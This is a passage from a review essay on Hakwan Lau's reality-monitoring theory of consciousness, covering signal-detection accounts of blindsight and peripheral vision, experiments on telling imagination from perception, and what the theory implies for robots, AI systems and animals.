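| Healthy vision | 10 | 14 | 2 | 92% | 84% | 16% |
| After the damage | 4 | 6 | 1 | 76% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Excitable moment | 12 | 16 | 2 | 92% | 98% | 50% |

The patient has lost half of their sensitivity but can still pick the interval with more activity, which is the correct choice about 76% of the time. (This is the share of a bell curve below d′/√2, or 0.71 standard deviations above the middle.) Yet activity exceeds the criterion of 12 on only about one stimulus trial in a thousand, so the patient almost always says they saw nothing. If the criterion had moved to 5, halfway between the new averages, they would have reported 69% of the stimuli.

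The model explains how someone can guess well while denying that they see anything. It doesn't explain why the criterion stays at 12 for years after the damage, when a mechanism that relies on an estimate of the usual noise level should have had time to adjust. It also doesn't settle the dispute with Phillips, who would attribute the strict criterion to how the patient answers.

Experiments on healthy people support the idea that the brain does not fully correct for changes in noise. When visual neurons are more excitable just before a stimulus, people more often report stimuli that aren't there. When asked which stimulus appeared, they also rate it as more visible and feel more confident, without being more accurate. Dobromir Rahnev, Lau and colleagues reported in 2012 that adding noise directly to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. The excitability results are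 fairly good evidence for Lau because visibility changes while accuracy doesn't, as in his own matched experiments. But they do not show that the criterion is in the prefrontal cortex. It could equally be in the sensory areas, or in how people decide to answer.

Michel also expects the discriminator to reject some real objects, if they produce signals that resemble false ones. A contact lens with a tiny projector can keep an image on the same spot of the retina however the eye moves, which objects in the world hardly ever do. The image usually fades from view. Something similar may happen when a bright yellow disc vanishes in front of a rotating grid of blue crosses. Joshua New and Brian Scholl argue that the disc vanishes because it resembles a defect in the eye, which would also stay still while the scene moved.

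In both cases something vanishes from experience, so these results bear on consciousness and not only on judgement. But researchers had known about the fading images since the 1950s, and New and Scholl's explanation does not need a prefrontal monitor. The theory can explain both effects, but they give little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

### How rich experience is

Most people feel that they see a whole scene in detail, although vision is poor away from the point they are looking at. Local theorists think experience is as rich as it seems, because the sensory areas hold more than people can report. Global theorists usually think it is poorer than it seems, and point out how often people miss large changes in a scene. Lau takes reports of richness seriously, though he thinks they can be wrong (p. 92), and explains them by inflation.

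In several studies, including one with a driving simulator, people reported more stimuli that weren't there, and were overconfident, when detecting stimuli at the edge of their vision. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in the centre of vision, activity averages 0 without a stimulus and 2 with one, with a standard deviation of 1. If people report a stimulus whenever activity exceeds a criterion of 1, they report 84% of stimuli and give false alarms on 16% of empty trials. At the edge, the standard deviation is 2, and an experimenter compensates with a stronger stimulus that averages 4, so d′ is 2 in both places. If the criterion is still 1, people now report 93% of stimuli and give false alarms on 31% of empty trials. The discriminator would be underestimating the noise at the edge of vision. Another proposal, from 2021, is that the discriminator relies on a wrong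 assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

Phillips and Brown point out that Lau's discussion allows two conclusions. One is that experience at the edge of vision is sparse, and people misjudge it as rich because they apply a lenient criterion to unconscious signals. The other is that the reality monitor itself applies the lenient criterion, so that weak signals count as genuine perception and experience is rich but unreliable. On the second view, people in the example above would really experience a flash on 31% of the empty trials. As with blindsight, we can't tell which conclusion is right from hits and false alarms.

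Michel attributes the effect to the discriminator, which favours the second reading. Phillips and Brown find that reading particularly interesting because it accounts for rich experience without a local theory. It explains why the edge of vision seems full of things better than it explains why those things seem detailed, because a pointer can only lead to stored information and a lenient criterion adds no detail to a poor signal.

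### Why experiences feel as they do

Michel acknowledges that the theory is incomplete, because it explains which states are conscious but not why seeing red feels different from seeing green. To explain the difference, Lau borrows the idea of a quality space from the philosopher David Rosenthal. Rosenthal holds that red and green look different because people can tell them apart, rather than the other way round. If someone's d′ is 1 for telling a certain red from an orange and 5 for telling it from a green, the red lies much closer to the orange in this space. Its distances from all the other colours make up what it is like to see it.

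Lau connects this map to the pointers through the visual cortex, where similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons and so have similar addresses. A pointer to red would therefore contain some information about which experiences resemble red. This might also explain why people find describing red harder than saying that it is more like orange than green. The pointer gives only a location, and the information stored there does not translate easily into words.

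Michel also links the discriminator to Rosenthal's theory, in which discriminability determines how things look. The discriminator tracks how far a signal stands out from noise, which is a measure of how easily a person can discriminate it. But a discriminator could track how well red stands out from noise without tracking how well it stands out from orange. Lau's addresses are a more promising source for the comparisons between colours.

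Smell is harder to fit into the theory, because the brain areas that process it lack the neat spatial layout of the visual areas. Lau replies that physical layout isn't essential. If someone scrambled the positions of the neurons in a visual system but kept all their connections, the system would still do the same computations (p. 207). Phillips and Brown are not convinced that this reply is enough. Lau is right that position alone should not matter, but he still has to show that similar smells have similar addresses in the sense his theory needs.

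Emotions and thoughts are a bigger problem, as Lau admits (pp. 165, 183–86). A perceived flash of light can be real or a product of noise, but it is hard to say what the equivalent distinction would be for a thought about calculus. Phillips and Brown also ask how a quality space could capture the difference between thinking about calculus and thinking about cricket. Some philosophers believe all consciousness is perceptual, in which case there would be nothing left to explain. Lau speculates about a "narrative system" that uses perceptions the monitor has accepted, but he gives no detailed account of what thinking feels like.

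### Telling imagination from perception

People are also conscious of what they imagine, so Lau's mechanism has to both keep noise out of experience and mark some conscious experiences as perception and others as imagination or memory. Phillips and Brown question whether a single decision could do all of this. Dijkstra and colleagues raise the possibility that the prefrontal circuits that may separate reality from noise also separate reality from imagination. Most experiments have tested how people tell imagination from perception. They can show that the brain monitors reality, but not that this monitoring makes anything conscious, because participants may be conscious of both the real and the imagined things they judge.

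In the best-known early experiment, from 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects there. All of them took the pictures for their own imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a modern version online. People imagined tilted stripes while they watched flickering noise. On the tenth and last trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared, either at the same tilt as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would start looking for them.

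When the tilts matched, 41% of people said that the stripes were real, compared with 25% when they did not. Those who judged matching stripes real also gave their imagery a higher rating for vividness, 3.1 out of 5 on average against 2.2. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together:

combined strength = imagined strength + α × perceived strength

where α is the weight of the perceived signal. People judge the result to be real if it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, imagery with a strength of 2 is not enough, but a faint stimulus that adds 1 brings the total to 3. If imagination instead suppressed matching perception, as Perky's results suggested, people should have judged the matching stripes real less often. In a second experiment with no real stripes at all, people who wrongly reported some also rated their imagery as more vivid.

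*Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) had likewise found that imagining a stimulus made people readier to report it. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked whether people notice this effect. In the first experiment, 102 participants looked for faint stripes while they imagined the same stripes, stripes at right angles to them, or nothing. Compared with imagining nothing, imagining the same stripes made participants readier to report them, lowering their criterion from 0.22 to 0.01, but didn't improve their sensitivity. In the second, with 111 participants, the criterion fell from 0.35 to 0.23.

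Participants' confidence shifted along with their answers, and in the second experiment they were more confident about "yes" when they imagined the same stripes. Someone who knew that imagination was adding to the signal should have been less confident when they said "yes". Yet when asked afterwards, participants correctly said that imagining the stripes had made them more likely to report them, though their estimates of the effect's size did not predict how large it had been for them.

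One would expect this result if an automatic mechanism made the error and the error then affected confidence. The result also agrees with Michel's suggestion that people use some of the discriminator's processing when they rate their confidence. But participants reported whether there were stripes on the screen, not what their experience was like, so the result concerns judgements of reality more than consciousness.

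Brain imaging suggests roughly where such judgements might occur. Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people and found that activity in the anterior insula and two frontal areas varied with both the vividness of imagined pictures and the visibility of real ones. A program trained to tell vivid from faint pictures of one kind was right about the other kind only 52% to 53% of the time, where chance was 50%.

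Dijkstra's group reported a more direct test in *Neuron* in 2025. The fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, was active both when people imagined lines and when they saw them, according to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*. People judged the lines real when fusiform activity was strong enough, and activity in the anterior insula rose with it. Dijkstra told Scientific American that hallucinations in schizophrenia may come from problems in setting this threshold.

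*Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) describes the finding as higher brain regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus, which is the arrangement Lau's theory needs. The location fits the theory less well. Live Science places the anterior insula in the prefrontal cortex, but anatomists usually treat the insula as a separate region. The study also shows that the two areas are active together, which does not prove that one monitors the other.

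Some evidence points to the prefrontal cortex. Michel cites studies in which activity in its outer part differed between seeing something and holding it in memory, even though activity in the visual cortex was similar. The size of a fold near the middle of the frontal lobe also correlates with how well people do on tests of reality monitoring, and its shape helps distinguish people with schizophrenia who hallucinate from those who do not.

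Even if the prefrontal cortex does monitor reality, it may not do so in the way Lau proposes. His theory requires a dedicated signal that marks sensory activity as real. Stephen Fleming, who worked on the experiments with Dijkstra, has a rival higher-order theory in which the main cue is how vivid the activity is, and the results from 2023 and 2025 fit Fleming's theory at least as well. In *How does your brain know what's real?* (2026), Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues are working with Dijkstra to test three theories against each other: Lau's, Fleming's, and one in which the higher-order state itself represents what the person sees. They looked in two existing sets of brain scans for areas that respond differently to perception and imagination, whatever the object. They found candidates in the prefrontal, parietal and visual cortex, but have not yet tested whether the signal there is independent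 of vividness.

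## What the book implies for machines and animals

Lau defines the reality monitor by its function, which is to classify sensory activity by its source and pass the result to a system that forms beliefs. Nothing in that description requires neurons. If the description is complete, a machine that performed this function would consciously perceive, and an animal that couldn't perform it would not.

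### Lau's functionalism

Lau writes that "information processing is all that matters" (p. 138) and calls this "the very premise of cognitive neuroscience" (p. 137). Philosophers call this view functionalism, which holds that a mind depends on what processing a system does, not on what it is made of. For comparison, an abacus and a pocket calculator can both add, though they have no parts in common.

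The second claim is hard to accept as it stands. Neuroscientists can model the brain as an information processor without believing that processing alone produces experience, just as meteorologists can model a storm without believing that the model produces rain. Phillips and Brown also think it is far from obvious that consciousness is independent of biology. Researchers who doubt that independence, such as the biological theorists Lau leaves out, argue that it is too early to assume the mind is a kind of computer, because nobody has a complete theory of the mind.

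Lau accuses local theorists of abandoning functionalism and drifting towards panpsychism, the view that even things like electrons have some experience (pp. 136–37, 144). The worry is that if sensory activity is conscious whatever the rest of the mind does with it, similar activity in a very simple system might be conscious too. Phillips and Brown answer that sensory areas also process information. A local theorist can say that consciousness depends on this processing, whatever material carries it out, provided the processing is complex and distinctive enough to rule out electrons. Some local theorists do think biology matters, but a local theory doesn't require this, so Lau's argument works only against some of them.

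Lau objects that global theories predict "that very simple computer programs and robots may be conscious" (p. 131). In the 1960s, programmers developed "blackboard systems", in which one module could post information for the others to read. If making information widely available were enough for consciousness, some of those programs might have been conscious. But Lau's own theory has a similar consequence. He thinks most simple robots are not conscious, but accepts that people could build relatively simple ones that were (pp. 166–69).

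### A robot with a discriminator

Michel retells the thought experiment that Lau uses to make this plausible. A robot has colour sensors and a general system for forming rational beliefs. The sensors are noisy, so the red one sometimes becomes active when nothing red is there. A discriminator determines which activity reflects the world and sends the belief system a pointer to that activity.

Suppose the discriminator wrongly classifies a burst of noise in the red sensor as a real signal. The robot may know from other evidence that nothing red is present, but it would still report an urge to believe that something red is there, much as people do with a visual illusion. Suppose instead that an engineer stops the discriminator from monitoring the red sensor. The sensor still responds to red things, but the robot forms no perceptual beliefs about them, which resembles blindsight.

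The robot might also have red and blue sensors that produce nearly the same signals. The discriminator would then send a pointer to the same address for both colours. The robot could learn that people call one surface red and the other blue, and still report that they look the same to it. If asked whether yellow is more like pink or blue, it would answer from how its own sensors respond, not from the physics of light. Michel thinks this goes some way towards giving the robot a subjective perspective.

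Lau admits that some readers will still doubt that the robot experiences anything, and asks what more plausible candidates there are (pp. 211–12). He mentions an inactive set of logic gates, a piece of brain tissue in a dish and a simple network that can broadcast information. These are unflattering examples of what integrated information theory, local theories and global theories, respectively, might count as conscious. A global theorist could reasonably propose a better example, such as a robot that shares information among vision, memory, planning and speech. The comparison also leaves out anything alive, which is what a biological theorist would choose.

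Much depends on the robot's belief system. A short program could store "red: yes" under the label "belief", but few people would say it believed anything. If Lau requires beliefs that the robot can combine, revise and act on, the robot is not so simple, and he has a better answer to the charge that his theory is as permissive as global theories. He would then need to explain how much the beliefs contribute to making the robot conscious and how much the discriminator does.

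Phillips and Brown note that it is easy to conceive of a "zombie" with a reality monitor, a system that does all the right processing but experiences nothing. We can imagine the same of any mechanism, including a human brain, so the objection is not specific to Lau's theory, but it does mean that the robot's reports cannot settle whether it has experiences. According to Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, Lau claims only to address the hard problem "better than prominent alternative views" (p. 29).

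### What changed after 2017

Before the book, Lau had written about conscious machines with Stanislas Dehaene, a leading global workspace theorist, and Sid Kouider. Their 2017 paper, *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, divided consciousness into two kinds of processing. C1 is the global availability of information for decisions and report. C2 is self-monitoring, which includes knowing how confident to be, noticing one's own errors and telling perception from imagination. They labelled all other processing C0, or unconscious, and placed most neural networks of the time in that category.

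Their example was a car with its low-fuel light on. The light flashes, but the rest of the car doesn't respond, and it drives past petrol stations that are on its own GPS map. With C1, the fuel gauge would share its information with the navigation system, and the two could plan a stop. With C2, the car would also keep a record of its own abilities, estimate how likely each was to succeed and detect when a part had failed. They wrote that a machine with both would behave "as though it were conscious". In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel summarizes their argument more boldly, as saying that a few straightforward tweaks could make self-driving cars conscious.

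Olivia Carter and six colleagues, including Block and Lamme, objected in a letter to *Science* that the paper addressed subjective experience only in its final paragraph. They considered neither kind of processing necessary or sufficient for experience, and pointed out that many AI systems already had some version of both. Dehaene and colleagues replied that the objection assumed the point in dispute. They went further than in the original paper, writing that subjective states were "on the verge of becoming implementable in machines". They called the insistence on the hard problem unproductive.

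By 2022, Lau no longer treated global availability as a kind of consciousness in its own right, and he rejected global theories partly because they might count simple programs as conscious. Reality monitoring, which the 2017 paper described as a neglected part of C2, is now the centre of his theory. The paper had already suggested using adversarial networks to build a reality monitor. The other parts of C2 matter less, because a brain can monitor its errors without the person experiencing them. In one of the paper's own examples, typists slow down after a mistake even when they don't consciously notice it. Lau therefore needs to explain why monitoring perception should produce experience when monitoring typing does not. He would presumably answer that the reality monitor feeds the belief system.

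### Looking for a discriminator in AI systems

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors published a report that turned several theories of consciousness into checklists for AI. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, explain that the method is to find indicators associated with leading theories and then assess whether a system satisfies them. Michel was one of the authors, but Lau was not. They based four of their 14 indicators on higher-order theories, mainly Lau's. The table applies these to Lau's robot and to a generative adversarial network, the kind of system that gave the discriminator its name:

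| Indicator | Lau's robot | Generative adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| Perception that is generative, top-down or noisy | Yes, its sensors are noisy | Yes, one network generates pictures |
| Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | Yes | Partly: it separates real pictures from generated ones |
| A general belief system that guides action and tends to follow the monitor | Yes, if its beliefs guide what it does | No |
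| Sparse and smooth coding that produces a quality space | Partly: similar colours produce similar signals | Partly: similar pictures often have similar codes |

The network lacks the third indicator because its discriminator's output only serves to adjust the two networks during training. No part of the system uses that output to determine what is in the world, and engineers often discard the discriminator after training.

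The 2023 report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Its detailed case studies concerned global workspaces and embodied agents, so reality monitoring received less scrutiny. The later *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) uses indicators to inform credences, or degrees of belief, about particular systems. Lau's theory might contribute to such an estimate as follows:

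credence from PRM = P(functionalism) × P(PRM, if functionalism is true) × P(the system has the mechanism)

With invented values of 50%, 20% and 30%, the result is 3%. Other theories would add to the 3%, and examining the system more closely could change only the 30%.

Language models are difficult to assess because they learn from what people write. A model could produce every report that Lau's robot makes by imitating human descriptions of illusions, without having a discriminator. Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness*, warns that such mimicry will soon lead millions of users to attribute human-like consciousness to AI companions. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) later discusses mimicry too. In the PRISM interview *Megan Peters*, Peters, a former student of Lau's, distinguishes deliberate reflection on one's own thinking from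 more automatic self-monitoring. She says current language models can imitate some features of metacognition but still fall short of it.

Confidence scores would not amount to the discriminator Lau describes, because a model could estimate how likely its answer is to be right without tracking whether the activity behind it came from the user's text or from the model's own guesses. A discriminator would have to track this automatically and influence what the model then treated as true, even when the model had evidence to the contrary. Researchers could test for one by activating the internal representation of a word that isn't in the text and checking whether the model treats it as part of the input. They could also disable the suspected discriminator. If Lau's account applied, the model should still be able to use some of the information in the text while reporting that it had received none,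 as a blindsight patient does.

### Life and the choice between theories

Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so he would not accept that a machine is conscious even if it clearly had a discriminator. In his view, the brain perceives and predicts ultimately to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive, and feelings arise from that regulation. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. A program can move from one computer to another, but a neuron's signalling is closely tied to the chemistry that keeps the neuron alive.

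Most scientists and philosophers of mind accept that consciousness could exist in different materials, according to *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog. This doesn't commit them to Lau's functionalism, because a silicon-based alien might be alive, with its own metabolism, and so could be conscious on Seth's view too. Lau and Seth disagree about a machine that monitors reality but has no body to maintain. Seth's evidence shows that life and perception are closely linked in animals, but not that experience is impossible without life. Lau has no experiment that separates experience from life either, because everyone who has ever reported an experience was alive.

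The indicator method does not help here, because the 2023 report adopted functionalism as a working assumption. Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote the report, thinks the uncertainty goes further, because influential theories give incompatible answers about the same machine and none is secure enough to decide between them. Integrated information theory, for example, may imply that some existing AI systems are slightly conscious. He would say that nobody knows the first two numbers in the calculation above. Lau's robot therefore helps show what Lau's theory implies, but it is a weak basis for deciding how to treat a real robot.

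### Animals without a prefrontal cortex

Lau is more doubtful about consciousness in many animals than in his robot. Phillips and Brown ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex handle noise in their sensory areas, which presumably have as much of it as ours. If these animals filter out the noise in some other way, that mechanism might also produce consciousness, and it becomes unclear why humans need a reality monitor.

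Lau's functionalism also makes it harder for him to rely on anatomy. If only the processing matters, an animal could monitor reality with a different part of its brain, so lacking a prefrontal cortex would be weak evidence that it doesn't. The evidence suggests that monkeys do monitor reality, since their prefrontal neurons distinguish seeing from remembering, as Dehaene and colleagues note.

Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel suggest an answer to the reviewers' question, based on how slow conscious vision seems to be. In one experiment they discuss, people watched a moving stream of paired bars and judged whether the first pair was offset to the left or right. They were correct 75% of the time, but fell to chance when a pair with the opposite offset appeared up to 450 milliseconds later. If they had already consciously seen the first offset, the later pair should have come too late to change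 what they saw. They might have seen the first offset and forgotten it before they could report it, but Fleming and Michel reply that one could say the same about ordinary masking, and few people do.

Vision this slow is of little use to most fish. A beam of bluish light loses 63% of its strength within about 24 metres in clear ocean water and 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water, but in air it travels more than 25 kilometres before losing as much. A fish often has to flee as soon as it sees a predator, whereas a land animal may have time to imagine several escape routes. Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver simulated prey trying to reach safety while a predator chased it. Planning outperformed habit by the most when the prey had a moderate number of obstacles to hide behind.

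An animal that plans in this way has to keep imagined predators separate from real ones and decide when it has enough evidence to stop looking and act. Fleming and Michel propose that reality monitoring, and visual consciousness with it, evolved to solve these two problems after vertebrates moved onto land. They allow for exceptions in the water, including dolphins, octopuses and some coral reef fish. They predict that most fish would not show the long delays found in the experiment with the bars.

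On this account, a fish could deal with noise by reacting only to strong signals, without representing anything about its own mind. That answers the reviewers' first question, but it weakens one of Lau's reasons for the monitor. If a simple threshold can deal with noise in a fish, it might do so in a person too, and the case for the monitor would then rest mainly on the need to tell perception from imagination. In *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, Peters points out that Fleming and Michel assume a slow monitor that labels only one representation as real, and explores whether other ways of deciding are possible.

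### Declarations about animals

In April 2024, more than 280 researchers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They agreed that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They also agreed that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect an animal.

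Lau (2024) objected in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* that most of the evidence concerned flexible behaviour, such as learning and problem-solving, rather than subjective experience. People with blindsight can avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats that they say they don't see. Decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Birch, who helped write the declaration, told Lau that experience and flexible behaviour might still turn out to be the same in practice, or at least closely related.

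Lau's argument is strongest against the claim about mammals and birds, because "strong scientific support" suggests that researchers already know how to measure experience in animals. The argument depends partly on blindsight being unconscious, which Phillips disputes. It is much weaker against the claim about fish and insects, because a possibility can be realistic even when the evidence falls well short of proof. Lau would like to believe that birds and non-human mammals are probably conscious. In *Evaluating animal consciousness*, Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) are more optimistic about research and describe an emerging field that studies animal feelings scientifically.

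Lau also had practical concerns. He warned in The Transmitter that media reports could encourage misinformed activism, and that statements about fish sentience had reportedly made research harder to fund. He feared that the field would lose the respect of serious people if it kept making ethical pronouncements on subjects such as abortion, lab-grown brain tissue and AI sentience. He wrote that current research calls for prudence and humility, a more cautious position than he took in 2018, when he and his co-authors thought conscious machines were close.
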